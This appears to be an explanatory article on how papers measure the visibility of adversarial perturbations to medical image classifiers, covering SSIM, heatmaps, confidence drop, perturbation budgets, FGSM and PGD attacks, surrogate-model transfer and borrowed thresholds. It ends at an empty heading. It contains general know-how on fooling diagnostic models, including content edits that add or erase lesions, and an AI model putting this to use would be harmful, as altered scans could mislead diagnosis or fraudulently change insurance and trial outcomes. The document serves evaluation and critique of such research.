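# Measuring how visible an adversarial change is in medical images: SSIM, heatmaps and confidence drop

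## What SSIM, heatmaps and confidence drop are each asked to show

Hospitals and researchers classify medical images with deep learning models, programs that learn from labelled examples. Given a chest X-ray, for instance, a model might return a score for pneumonia. An adversarial change is a deliberate alteration to the image that leads the model to a wrong output, and it can be too slight for a person to notice. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) described successful attacks on classifiers of chest X-rays, retinal photographs and skin images, and *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2019) printed altered examples of the same three kinds. The motive may be money. In *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems*, Bortsova, González-Gonzalo and colleagues (2020) point to insurance reimbursement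 and drug trials, where the person who submits the image could benefit from a changed reading.

Papers on adversarial attacks on medical images usually claim that the change is invisible and that the attack works. Much of the evidence takes three forms. The structural similarity index (SSIM) scores how similar two images are in local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 when they are identical. A saliency heatmap is a coloured overlay that marks the regions to which an explanation method attributes the model's output. The confidence drop is the model's score for the original class on the clean image minus its score for that class on the altered image.

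### Four questions about one X-ray

Take a chest X-ray of a patient with pneumonia, and a copy of it that an attacker has altered. Anyone comparing the two can ask:

1. Did the pixels change, and by how much?
2. Can a person tell?
3. Did the model rely on different regions of the image?
4. Did the model's decision change?

The answers can differ. Shifting every pixel by one grey level changes the image, but hardly anyone would see it. A model whose pneumonia score falls from 0.94 to 0.61 has become much less confident, but it still reports pneumonia if its decision threshold (the score above which it reports a finding) is 0.5.

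SSIM is calculated only from the pixel values of two images, so it is evidence of whether the pixels changed. It indicates whether a person can see the change only to the extent that the score matches human perception. Authors often leave out this condition. Li, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LatAtk*, which describes an attack on skin and retinal images, write that SSIM "directly reflects the concealment" of an attack. *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* (2026) makes a more careful claim, about as strong as SSIM can support, that a score of almost 100% "suggests" that clean and altered inputs look the same.

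A difference map, which shows where and by how much the pixels differ, also answers the question about pixels. It does not show which of the changed pixels affected the model's output, so it cannot explain why the model failed. Gabriel and Yusuf (2026), in *Adversarial Fragility and Language Vulnerability in Clinical AI*, nevertheless take the pattern in a tenfold-amplified difference map for chest X-rays to explain their model's failure.

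Heatmaps are meant to show which regions of an image the model relied on. Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska (2026), in *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks*, show a chest X-ray whose heatmap shifts after an attack and conclude that the shift demonstrates the attack's influence on decision-making. Li and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a common explanation method. But a heatmap is itself calculated from the altered image, and it can shift for reasons unrelated to the model's decision. *Input-Dependent Fisher Information for Local Sensitivity Analysis of Medical Image Classifiers* (2026) measured the correlation between clean and attacked maps for several methods. It warns that a low correlation shows sensitivity to that particular perturbation, but is not by itself evidence that the map faithfully reflects what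 drives the classifier.

The confidence drop measures how far an adversarial change moved one score, but not whether the score crossed the decision threshold. The attack success rate measures how often scores cross the threshold across a set of images.

One large experiment suggests that these answers are only loosely related. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (Curl, Ampomah and colleagues, 2026) tested 3,500 combinations of dataset, model, attack and attack strength. SSIM correlated strongly with the overall size of the pixel change (−0.96) but very weakly with attack success (−0.11). The second figure may be unreliable because the models had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and were not trained further on the medical images. A model that never learned the diseases will misclassify most clean images too, so a plain count of wrong answers would look high at any attack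 strength. Even so, SSIM would be the same whichever model received the images, because it depends only on the original and the altered image.

### How an attack makes the perturbation

The attacks in these papers mostly use gradients. For each pixel in an image, the gradient indicates whether brightening it slightly would raise or lower the model's error. An attack uses this to adjust the pixels so that the error grows, without changing the model, whereas training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the model so that its error shrinks.

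The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) changes an image in one step, moving every pixel up or down by the same small amount. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps, recalculating the gradient after each one and pulling back any pixel that has moved past a fixed limit. Both methods add a faint, noise-like grain that leaves the anatomy and disease in the image unchanged. Changing one pixel has little effect, but the effects add up across the 65,536 pixels in each X-ray that Bortsova and colleagues used.

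The small pixel changes in an adversarial perturbation add up only because of how they are arranged. Bortsova and colleagues tested this by measuring AUC, the chance that a model ranks a diseased image above a healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. An FGSM perturbation lowered the average AUC on chest X-rays from 0.75 to 0.55. When they shuffled the same perturbation values into random positions, the AUC stayed at 0.75.

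How well an attack works also depends on the threat model, which is a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's internals and can calculate its gradients, while in a black-box attack the attacker has no such access. Papers differ on what a black-box attacker can still do. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) lets the attacker submit inputs and see the labels, but Bortsova and colleagues don't allow even that. Their attacker builds the perturbation against a substitute, called a surrogate model, and relies on it also working against the real target.

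Attacks can carry over poorly from a surrogate model to the target. At the same attack strength, the target's AUC on chest X-rays fell from 0.75 to 0.48 when the two models shared a design and training data, but only to 0.69 when the surrogate had a different design and was trained on a smaller, separate set of images. Readers therefore need to know what the attacker knew about the target to interpret a claim that an attack "works".

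Attacks also differ in their goals. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack needs a specific wrong answer chosen in advance. The two goals are the same for a model that sorts X-rays into pneumonia and normal, because each image has only one possible wrong answer, but they differ once there are three or more classes.

In black-box tests, Bortsova and colleagues found that perturbations became perceptible before the attacks became highly effective, whereas white-box studies of medical images report near-maximal effects from far smaller changes. If a paper shows that changes are invisible at one strength and that attacks succeed at another, it has not shown that an attack succeeded on any image where the change was invisible.

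### The perturbation budget and its scales

Strength here means the perturbation budget, written as epsilon, which is the most any one pixel may change. Its size can only be interpreted relative to the intensity scale. Bortsova and colleagues chose a budget of 0.02 for images rescaled to between −1 and 1. That range is 2 units wide, so 0.02 is 1% of it, or about 2.55 of the 255 steps in an ordinary 8-bit greyscale image. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.02 would be twice as large a change.

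| Stated budget | Scale | Share of full range | Steps out of 255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −1 to 1 | 1% | 2.55 |
| 0.02 | 0 to 1 | 2% | 5.1 |
| 0.021 | 0 to 1 | 2.1% | 5.4 |
| 0.021 | after ImageNet normalisation | about 0.5% | about 1.2 |
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 3.1% | 8 |
| 8/255 | −1 to 1 | 1.6% | 4 |

The budget of 0.021 comes from Gabriel and Yusuf, who describe it as 2.1% of the full intensity range. They also normalised their images with the ImageNet statistics, subtracting an average and dividing by roughly 0.225, but they don't make clear whether they did this before or after the attack. If the attack came after normalisation, the true change was less than a quarter of the stated one. This makes it uncertain how large a change produced one of their main results, a fall in accuracy from 89.3% to 62.0% under a change they call imperceptible. The size of the change is similarly unclear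 in Curl and colleagues, who give budgets in 255ths but scale inputs from −1 to 1. Li and colleagues give the size of their perturbation as 0.01 in one passage and its maximum as 0.1 in another.

The MRI reconstruction paper has a budget of 0.000001. Whether that is small depends on the range of the data, since scanner data can come in units where typical values are themselves tiny.

Even a correctly converted budget doesn't determine how visible a change is. At a budget of 0.02, Bortsova and colleagues could already see a subtle change in chest X-rays, while retinal photographs and tissue slides looked almost unchanged.

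### Noise-like perturbations and content edits

The changes discussed so far leave the content of the image alone. An attacker can also make a content edit, by painting a lesion into a healthy lung or erasing one from a diseased lung. All three measures must then be interpreted differently, because the correct answer for the image may have changed along with the pixels.

If an edit adds a convincing tumour and the model then reports a tumour, the model may be reading the image correctly, and a radiologist given the same file might well say the same. The result still looks like a successful attack, because the model's score for "normal" collapses and its decision flips. The patient has no tumour, so the report is false and could cause serious harm, but the error comes from the altered image. Even a model that resisted every noise-like perturbation would offer no protection against this. Papers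 that count such cases together with noise attacks are therefore combining two different kinds of failure.

Bortsova and colleagues left content edits out of their study because they thought them the less likely threat. Realistic edits are hard to produce and control, they argued, while noise of small, bounded size is "guaranteed to look realistic". That is true only if the bound is small enough. In *Deceptive Tricks in Artificial Intelligence*, a review of attacks on eye images, Zbrzezny and Grzybowski (2023) fault an earlier study because its FGSM and speckle-noise attacks are detectable at first glance.

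Some attacks don't quite fit either description. An adversarial patch is a sticker-like shape placed on the image. It depicts no disease, but it isn't faint either; *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety* notes that patches are often obvious. The attack by Li and colleagues adds noise only inside the lesion, the part a doctor needs to see undisturbed. A dermatologist or an ophthalmologist has to judge whether it still looks like the same lesion, because the size of the noise does not determine this.

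### Three meanings of "visible"

A change may be visible in three senses. A viewer may notice it when comparing the altered image with the original, or in the altered image alone, without having seen the original. In the third sense, which matters most in a clinic, the change would lead a doctor to a different diagnosis.

These meanings closely match terms used by Gilmer and colleagues, who wrote about computer security in general, not diagnosis. An *indistinguishable* perturbation is one that a person cannot detect, and they chose the word to stress comparison with the starting image. A *non-suspicious* input only has to look like a real input. A *content-preserving* perturbation may be obvious, as long as the content survives. In their example, a pirate streaming a boxing match crops the picture to get past a copyright filter, and viewers see the cropping but do not mind. In radiology,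 preserving the content would mean that a competent reader still reaches the same diagnosis.

These meanings are easily confused. *SoK* (2024) formally defines indistinguishability using a "distinguisher", assumed to have human-like abilities, that takes one image and returns 0 or 1, so the definition doesn't involve a comparison with the original. Gabriel and Yusuf print clean and altered X-rays in adjacent columns and report that "visual inspection" confirmed the change to be imperceptible, but they don't describe who looked or under what conditions.

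Side-by-side viewing is usually the hardest test for an attacker to pass, since the viewer can compare the altered image with the original. It is also the test least like practice, where a radiologist opens a single file and has no untouched copy. A faint grain might be visible beside the original but go unnoticed alone, and leave the diagnosis unchanged. Erasing a nodule could leave a patient untreated because the altered X-ray looks ordinary.

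The meaning a study needs depends on who will look at the image. If an insurer's software reads the file and no person opens it, perhaps none of them matters much. Gilmer and colleagues complained that papers in this field assumed stealth without naming a situation that required it. They asked anyone who studies a set of rules for attackers to give at least one realistic case in which an attacker would have to follow them.

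## Computing SSIM for a clean and an altered medical image

SSIM is computed from both the clean image and the altered one, so at best it approximates how visible the change is to someone who sees the two side by side. Wang, Bovik and colleagues (2004) introduced it in *Image Quality Assessment* as a general score for damaged images and tested it on photographs degraded by compression. They reasoned that human vision is adapted to pick out structure, so a good score should penalise a blur more than a slight overall brightening, even when both change the pixel values by the same amount.

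### The formula

The calculation takes a small patch of the clean image and the patch at the same position in the altered image. It uses five numbers: the mean brightness of each patch (μ₁ and μ₂), the standard deviation of each (σ₁ and σ₂), which measures contrast, and the covariance between them (σ₁₂). The covariance is high when the pixels that are brighter than average in one patch are also brighter than average in the other. Three terms compare the patches:

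- Luminance: l = (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) / (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)
- Contrast: c = (2σ₁σ₂ + C₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)
- Structure: s = (σ₁₂ + C₃) / (σ₁σ₂ + C₃)

The first two equal 1 when the patches have the same mean and the same contrast. The structure term works like a correlation coefficient and turns negative if light and dark swap places. The local SSIM is the product of all three. With the usual choice of C₃ = C₂/2, the contrast and structure terms merge, which leaves the version that most software calculates:

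SSIM = [(2μ₁μ₂ + C₁)(2σ₁₂ + C₂)] / [(μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁)(σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ and C₂ keep the division stable where a patch is nearly black or nearly flat. C₁ = (0.01 × L)² and C₂ = (0.03 × L)², where L is the data range, the span of values a pixel can take. For an 8-bit image, L is 255, so C₁ is about 6.5 and C₂ about 58.5. Wang and colleagues call the factors 0.01 and 0.03 "somewhat arbitrary" and report that changing them made little difference in their experiments, which used photographs. In the smooth areas of a medical scan, however, the constants can largely determine the score.

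The patch is a window that slides across the image one pixel at a time. In the 2004 method it measures 11 by 11 pixels, and a bell-shaped (Gaussian) weighting makes the central pixels count most. Each position gives one local SSIM value. These values form the SSIM map, and papers usually report their plain average as a single score.

### A worked example

Suppose an attack adds noise with a standard deviation of 4 grey levels to an 8-bit image. FGSM with a budget of 4 levels does almost exactly this. If its upward and downward shifts balance within a patch, the mean stays the same and the luminance term is 1. Let v be the variance of the clean patch (its standard deviation squared). Noise that is uncorrelated with the patch adds its own variance of 16, so the altered patch has variance v + 16, while the covariance remains v. The formula becomes:

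SSIM = (2v + C₂) / (2v + 16 + C₂)

SSIM is 66.5/82.5, or about 0.81, for a smooth patch with v = 4, and 858.5/874.5, or about 0.98, for a textured patch with v = 400. The table also includes other textures, and its last column shows the results for noise of 8 levels.

| Standard deviation of clean patch | Variance v | Local SSIM, noise of 4 levels | Local SSIM, noise of 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|
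| 0 | 0 | 0.79 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 400 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 1,600 | 0.995 | 0.98 |

The noise is identical within each column. SSIM is designed to give the same noise a higher score on more textured images, because people find noise harder to see against a busy background. The same attack will therefore tend to get a lower SSIM on smooth scans than on textured tissue slides, and a higher SSIM in one paper than in another may reflect only a difference in the kind of image.

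In the textured rows, doubling the noise roughly quadruples the loss of SSIM. This is related to the fact that SSIM is not a true distance, as Brunet, Vrscay and Wang (2012) point out in *On the Mathematical Properties of the Structural Similarity Index*. Even 1 − SSIM, which is 0 for identical images, breaks the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For example, adding the same 4-level pattern twice to the patch with v = 400 gives a loss of 0.018 between the clean and once-altered patches and 0.017 between the once-altered and twice-altered patches. The loss between the clean and twice-altered patches is 0.069, about double the sum. Measuring the total loss after several processing steps therefore requires comparing the first version directly with the last, because the losses from the separate steps don't sum to the total.

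### Averaging and local changes

Suppose an attacker changes only a region of 32 by 32 pixels, where the local SSIM drops to 0.3, while the rest of the image still scores 1. In an image of 512 by 512 pixels, the region covers 0.4% of the area, so the average SSIM is about 0.997. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, it covers 2%, and the average is about 0.986. (Both figures ignore the windows that straddle the region's edge.) A very faint change spread over the whole image could also give an average of 0.997, so a reader can't tell the two kinds of change apart from that score alone.

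Averaging SSIM over the whole image is a particular problem for content edits. If an attacker erases the nodule a radiologist is looking for, the score may still be above 0.99. The same problem affects noise-like attacks confined to the lesion, such as the one by Li and colleagues. If a lesion fills 5% of the image and has a mean SSIM of 0.7, and the rest is unchanged, the whole image scores 0.985.

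Papers usually average SSIM scores a second time, over the test set. If 95 images score 0.99 and five score 0.80, the mean is 0.98, which hides the five low scores.

One remedy is to average the SSIM map over the lesion alone. Wang and colleagues weighted all regions equally but noted that some applications may give regions of interest more weight. It is best to calculate the map on the full image and then average within the lesion's outline, because cropping first changes which windows exist near the edge.

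Another option is to report the lowest values in the map. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Structural Similarity*, Venkataramanan, Wu and colleagues (2021) tested several substitutes for the plain average. One was the mean of the map's minimum, lower quartile, median, upper quartile and maximum. For the 32 by 32 region above, this gives 0.86 at either image size. They also tried giving extra weight to the lowest few per cent of values in the map, but this predicted human quality ratings less well than the plain average on all four of their databases. Those ratings were of the overall quality of photographs and videos, so the result is weak evidence about whether low values help to reveal an altered lesion.

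The best low value to report depends on the size of the lesion. In the 512-pixel image, the first percentile of the map is still 1 because the changed region covers less than 1% of the image, and only a lower percentile, such as about the 0.1th, shows the 0.3. In the 224-pixel image, the first percentile is already 0.3. The minimum always reflects the changed region, but a single odd window can set it, so it is safer to report both the minimum and a low percentile.

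### Data range, bit depth and display window

The data range, L, is the easiest setting to get wrong. Many scanners produce 12-bit data, with values from 0 to 4,095, which software stores in 16-bit files. If a patch has a variance of 10,000 and the noise added to it has a standard deviation of 100 levels, the local SSIM between the clean and noisy patches is about 0.78 with L set to 4,095. If the software instead assumes the full 16-bit range of 65,535, C₂ becomes much larger than the variance and covariance terms, and the same two patches score 0.997.

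Images rescaled to between 0 and 1 carry the same risk. *DSSIM* (2022), a paper on applying SSIM to floating-point data, and *Understanding SSIM* (2020), a critical study of the formula, both give L = 1 for such images. If L is left at 255 by mistake, a completely black image and a completely white one score 0.87 instead of the correct 0.0001.

Data scaled from −1 to 1 cause a different problem, because Wang and colleagues defined SSIM for values that are never negative. On that scale mid-grey is zero, where the luminance term is extremely sensitive. Brightening a flat mid-grey patch by 0.02 gives a local SSIM of 0.5, even with L correctly set to 2. The same brightening on the ordinary 0 to 255 scale gives 0.9998. Images should therefore be converted back to a scale that starts at zero before SSIM is calculated.

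Bit depth matters because image files store pixel values as whole numbers. Converting a 12-bit scan to 8 bits merges every 16 neighbouring levels into one, so a shift of 4 levels changes the stored value of only about a quarter of the pixels. The conversion removes much of the perturbation and may make the attack fail. An evaluator should compute SSIM on the file that the model actually receives, after rounding, and check that the attack still works on that file.

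For CT, SSIM also depends on the display window. CT scanners record density in Hounsfield units over a range of roughly 4,000 units, but a radiologist usually views a narrower band, which might be 400 units wide for soft tissue, displayed from black to white. Noise of 10 units on a patch with a standard deviation of 20 gives an SSIM of 0.994 over the full range and 0.90 in the 400-unit window. The 0.90 is closer to what the radiologist would see on the screen. Windowing can also raise the score, because tissue outside the band is displayed as solid black or white, which hides any change to it.

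### Black backgrounds

Many scans have a large black background, such as the air around a head or breast. Pixel values can't go below zero, so on pure black an attack of 4 levels leaves about half the pixels at 0 and raises the others to 4. The patch mean rises from 0 to 2 and the variance from 0 to 4. This makes the luminance term 0.62, the combined contrast and structure term 0.94, and the local SSIM about 0.58.

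SSIM's luminance term is known to exaggerate small brightness differences in dark areas. *Understanding SSIM* compares a flat black image with one that is 2 grey levels brighter, and the score is low although the two are difficult to tell apart. The same 2-level difference between a white image and a slightly darker one gives a score of almost 1.

The background can raise or lower an image's mean SSIM. Suppose it fills 40% of a scan and the anatomy averages 0.95. If the attack covers the whole frame and the background averages about 0.58, the image scores about 0.80. If the attack leaves the background unchanged, the image scores 0.97. The anatomy's SSIM is the same in both cases, so reporting it separately is more informative than either whole-image score.

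### Resizing, colour and compression

Shrinking an image averages neighbouring pixels, which partly cancels fine noise. If software replaces each 2 by 2 block of pixels with its mean, independent noise falls from 4 levels to 2. The SSIM of a smooth patch with variance v = 4 then rises from 0.81 to 0.94, assuming the patch's own variance hardly changes.

Some SSIM programs automatically shrink large images. Venkataramanan and colleagues compared popular implementations and called SSIM a "bendable ruler" because the implementations differ in so many details. The table shows part of their comparison.

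| Software | Window | Shrinks large images first | Treatment of borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-image | uniform or Gaussian | no | extends the image by reflection |
| TensorFlow | Gaussian | no | uses only windows that fit inside |
| MATLAB | Gaussian | no | uses only windows that fit inside |
| Scikit-Video | chosen by the user | yes | pads with zeros, then drops five border pixels |
| LIBVMAF | 11 by 11 Gaussian | yes | uses only windows that fit inside |

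Sources disagree on the default window size in scikit-image, a widely used Python library. Venkataramanan and colleagues list it as 11 by 11, while *Image Thresholding* (2026) gives 7. According to *DSSIM*, the user must set "gaussian_weights=True" and "use_sample_covariance=False" to match the 2004 method in that library. *DSSIM* also says that the library leaves the border values out of the average, so a change at the edge of a scan counts for less.

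SSIM also depends on the size of the images compared. Attacks usually alter the model's small input image, often 224 by 224 pixels, whereas a radiologist opens the full-size scan. An SSIM for the small image doesn't describe the full-size one. The two images must also line up pixel for pixel. If only the altered image has been resized, the score includes the blur from resizing as well as the effect of the attack.

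Colour matters in skin photographs, retinal photographs and stained tissue, but most software converts them to greyscale before computing SSIM, using a weighted sum in which green counts most and blue least. A perturbation that raises red by 4 levels and lowers green by 2 changes the grey value by less than a tenth of a level, so it barely affects SSIM. *Understanding SSIM* shows pairs of plainly different colours that score about 0.99, and advises against using the index on colour images at all. Some programs calculate SSIM separately for brightness and two colour channels, then combine the results with weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, which catches some colour changes but gives them little weight. Separate scores for red, green and blue would at least show which channel the attack altered.

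JPEG compression lowers SSIM even without an attack. In the examples that Wang and colleagues printed, it reduced the SSIM of photographs to between 0.99 and 0.69, depending on the image and the compression level. JPEG also discards fine detail, which may include part of the perturbation. If an attacker saves the altered scan as a JPEG, comparing it with the uncompressed original measures the combined effect of the attack and the compression. Also comparing it with a copy of the clean scan compressed at the same settings helps separate the two.

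### MS-SSIM, PSNR and the L2 norm

Multi-scale SSIM (MS-SSIM) repeats the comparison at five resolutions, halving the image's width and height each time. It calculates the contrast and structure terms at every scale and the luminance term only at the coarsest, then raises each result to an exponent set for its scale and multiplies them. MS-SSIM usually gives noise-like perturbations a higher score than ordinary SSIM does, because fine noise fades with every halving. A 224-pixel image is only 14 pixels wide at the last scale, barely larger than the window. Some papers use "MSSIM" to mean ordinary mean SSIM rather than MS-SSIM.

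Many papers add two older measures. Both start from the mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between corresponding pixels. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses it in decibels, and a higher value means a smaller change:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(L² / MSE)

The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared differences, or equivalently of the product of the MSE and the number of pixels. Noise of 4 grey levels has an MSE of 16, so its PSNR is 36.1 dB in an 8-bit image of any size. Its L2 norm is 896 for a greyscale image of 224 by 224 pixels and 2,048 for one of 512 by 512. On an intensity scale from 0 to 1, these norms are 3.5 and 8.0. An L2 value is hard to interpret without the image size and intensity scale. PSNR, like SSIM, depends on the data range. In the 12-bit example above, PSNR is 32 dB with the correct range and 56 dB with the wrong one.

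For noise of one kind, PSNR and L2 mostly repeat what SSIM has already shown. In the worked example the only property of the noise that enters the formula is its variance, which is also its MSE. Once the image is fixed, a stronger attack lowers SSIM and PSNR and raises L2, all in step. Horé and Ziou (2010), in *Image quality metrics*, derived the link in general form. When the two images have the same mean brightness and the constants are negligible,

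PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(L² / 2σ₁₂) + 10 × log₁₀(SSIM / (1 − SSIM))

The formula is for 8-bit images, where L is 255. It works well for the textured patch with v = 400, where leaving out the constants changes SSIM only from 0.982 to 0.980 and the formula gives the correct PSNR of 36.1 dB. For the smooth patch with v = 4, leaving out the constants lowers SSIM from 0.81 to 0.33. The exact link therefore does not hold in smooth areas, but the ranking of weaker and stronger noise stays the same. The strong correlation that Curl and colleagues found between SSIM and the size of the pixel change is consistent with these calculations. A paper that lists a high SSIM, a high PSNR and a low L2 norm for one noise attack is in effect reporting the same finding with three measures.

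Images with the same PSNR can have very different SSIM values when they are damaged in different ways. Wang and colleagues altered a photograph of a boat in five ways, each with an MSE of 210 and hence a PSNR of about 24.9 dB. SSIM was 0.99 after a uniform brightening and 0.92 after a contrast stretch, but 0.77 with scattered black and white pixels, 0.71 with blur and 0.69 with JPEG compression. An evaluator comparing a noise attack with a blurring attack therefore learns more from both SSIM and PSNR than from either alone.

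In the same paper, Wang and colleagues started from a noisy image with an SSIM of 0.30 and rearranged the error while holding the MSE fixed. They could push SSIM up to 0.93 or down to −0.54, which shows how much room an attacker has to change SSIM without changing the MSE. Pochimireddy, Siripuram and Channappayya (2021) built SSIM into the attack in *Can Perceptual Guidance Lead to Semantically Explainable Adversarial Perturbations?* Their method looks for the change that most increases the model's error while keeping similarity above a chosen minimum. Because the attacker sets that minimum, a high SSIM for this kind of attack isn't independent evidence that the change is hard to see.

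### Settings to report

Someone repeating the calculation on the same two images should get the same score. For that, and to show where an image changed most, a paper needs to give:

- the software and its version, the shape and size of the window, and how it treats borders;
- the data range L, the intensity scale and bit depth at the moment of calculation, and the display window for CT;
- the image size used for the comparison, and the method and order of any resizing;
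- the treatment of colour, with separate channel scores if the images are in colour;
- whether the score describes the image in memory or the saved file, with the file format and compression quality;
- separate scores for the whole image, the anatomy without background, and the lesion or edited region;
- the spread of scores across the test set, including the worst image;
- SSIM maps for several images on one fixed colour scale, including the worst, with the minimum and a low percentile small enough to catch a lesion.

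## Deciding whether an SSIM value means the change is invisible

Two evaluators who use the same settings will get the same SSIM for the same pair of images, say 0.98. To conclude that nobody can see the change, they also need a threshold, a score above which people stop noticing changes. SSIM's formula doesn't include one, so someone has to find it by showing altered images to people, and a threshold found with one kind of image, change or screen may not hold for another.

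### Six budgets, three kinds of image

Bortsova and colleagues faced this problem when choosing a budget for their main experiments. They attacked retinal photographs, chest X-rays and small patches of lymph node tissue with FGSM and PGD, at six budgets from 0.01 to 0.06 on the scale from −1 to 1. To judge visibility, the first authors viewed altered and original images side by side, using a subset of each kind of image at each budget. The team also calculated the mean SSIM over the complete test sets of 10,644 retinal photographs, 25,596 X-rays and 32,768 tissue patches.

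The table shows the AUC measured under FGSM, with a surrogate model trained on the same data as the target. FGSM changes almost every pixel by the full budget, so the PSNR can be estimated from each budget.

| Budget | Grey levels out of 255 | Implied PSNR (dB) | AUC, retinal photographs | AUC, chest X-rays | AUC, tissue patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 0.01 | 1.28 | 46.0 | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
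| 0.02 | 2.55 | 40.0 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.03 | 3.83 | 36.5 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| 0.04 | 5.10 | 34.0 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| 0.05 | 6.38 | 32.0 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.06 | 7.65 | 30.5 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.33 |

Only the X-rays showed a noticeable change at 0.02. Mean SSIM also differed between the three kinds of image at the same budget. The authors suggest that differences in colour, contrast, resolution and evenness of texture may explain this. FGSM gave a lower SSIM than PGD throughout, as expected, because PGD's repeated steps can leave many pixels short of the limit.

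They settled on 0.02, the largest budget at which the change was still subtle in all three. Higher budgets hardly lowered the AUC further on X-rays, but on tissue patches they made the attack considerably stronger and the change easier to see.

The viewing was informal. The authors knew which images they had altered, and they don't report how many they looked at, on what screen, or whether they agreed with each other. They also didn't test whether the change became noticeable at the same SSIM in all three kinds of image, which a general threshold would require.

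They write that there is no accepted threshold at which SSIM, or any similar measure, shows that a perturbation is imperceptible. Anyone proposing one would have to check it against human vision, and they think a blinded study with medical experts would be the best way to judge visibility. They also ask researchers to state their criterion for visibility, explain how they applied it, and print full-size or enlarged images that readers can examine.

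### The cut-off of 0.985 and 40 dB

Some papers use a threshold anyway. Nakajima, Maeda and colleagues (2025) write in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense via Brain Activity Integration Without Adversarial Examples* that people cannot perceive a change when SSIM is above 0.985 and PSNR is above 40 dB. They wanted to protect CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using brain scans of a person looking at everyday photographs. That person had seen only the clean photographs, so the researchers needed to argue that the attacked versions would have looked the same.

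They tested four attacks at a budget of 2/255. The mean PSNR ranged from 43.3 to 44.6 dB and the mean SSIM from 0.985 to 0.989, and they concluded that all four attacks were imperceptible. But the lowest mean SSIM equals the cut-off, so some of the 982 test photographs must have scored below it unless the scores for that attack barely varied.

Nakajima and colleagues attribute the cut-off to a previous study. The only work on image quality in their reference list is a 2013 conference paper on image compression by Ponomarenko and colleagues. Similar numbers appear in another paper from the same circle of researchers, Krivenko, Zemliachenko and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Software Tool for Compressing Optical Images with Required Output Quality*, which dates from 2013 despite its later online posting. They also appear in a later paper on dental X-rays by Krylova, Kryvenko and colleagues,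 in *A Fast Noniterative Visually Lossless Compression of Dental Images Using AGU-M Coder*. These two papers attach the numbers to different measures:

| Paper | SSIM-type threshold | PSNR-type threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Krivenko and colleagues | 0.985 for "MSSIM" | 40 dB for PSNR-HVS-M |
| Krylova and colleagues | 0.985 for multi-scale SSIM | 41 dB for PSNR-HVS-M, 36 dB for ordinary PSNR |
| Nakajima and colleagues | 0.985 for SSIM | 40 dB for ordinary PSNR |

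PSNR-HVS-M is a version of PSNR adjusted for human vision, giving less weight to errors that the eye is poor at seeing, such as noise hidden in a busy texture. "MSSIM" in the first row almost certainly means multi-scale SSIM, because the first two papers share two authors and the second spells the name out. The numbers seem to have been used first for these two specialised measures and later applied to two simpler ones with similar names.

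The mix-up doesn't necessarily make the cut-off too lenient. Multi-scale SSIM usually scores fine noise higher than ordinary SSIM does, so 0.985 is harder to reach on the ordinary version. An ordinary PSNR of 40 dB is also stricter than the 36 dB that Krylova and colleagues give. If the original thresholds were right for adversarial noise, the borrowed ones would be stricter than necessary.

There is little reason to think these thresholds are right for adversarial noise. Krivenko and colleagues state them without describing any test with observers. Their examples are one band of a remote-sensing image, an aerial photograph, an ordinary greyscale picture and one MRI scan, all compressed. They call the remaining distortions practically invisible, or hard to notice by eye, which is weaker than saying that nobody can see them.

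Krylova and colleagues credit their thresholds to an analysis of TID2013, a database of 3,000 distorted versions of 25 reference images. That analysis came out in 2015, two years after Krivenko and colleagues used 0.985, so it can't be the original source of that number. The database also isn't medical, and its volunteers compared images for quality rather than judging whether a change was visible.

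Compression also damages an image differently from an attack. Both papers used compression methods designed to put more of the error where the eye is less likely to notice it, whereas FGSM adds grain to smooth areas as well as textured ones.

The X-rays of Bortsova and colleagues provide a rough check. Their budget of 0.02 corresponds to a PSNR of 40 dB under FGSM, which is on the borderline of the PSNR cut-off, but they could see the change, at least side by side with the original. The SSIM half of the cut-off might have ruled these X-rays out. By the SSIM formula, noise of that size scores above 0.985 only where the clean patch has a standard deviation of more than about 14 grey levels, and smooth parts of an X-ray would vary less than that.

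Even for compression, a single cut-off in decibels works badly. *JPEG and BPG visually lossless image compression via KonJND-1k database* found that the point where compression starts to become visible varied across images by about 20 dB of PSNR for JPEG and 15 dB for BPG, a newer format. A gap of 20 dB is a hundredfold difference in mean squared error. Because distortion becomes visible at such different levels, one cut-off will be too strict for many images and too lenient for others.

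Thresholds for different measures can also give conflicting results for the same image. Both 36 dB for PSNR and 41 dB for PSNR-HVS-M are supposed to mark the point at which damage becomes visible. For one detailed fragment of a dental X-ray, Krylova and colleagues could have compressed the file by a factor of about 40 under the PSNR threshold, but only about 15 under the PSNR-HVS-M threshold. They trusted the stricter threshold because they consider PSNR-HVS-M much closer to human judgement.

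### How SSIM compares with expert judgement of medical images

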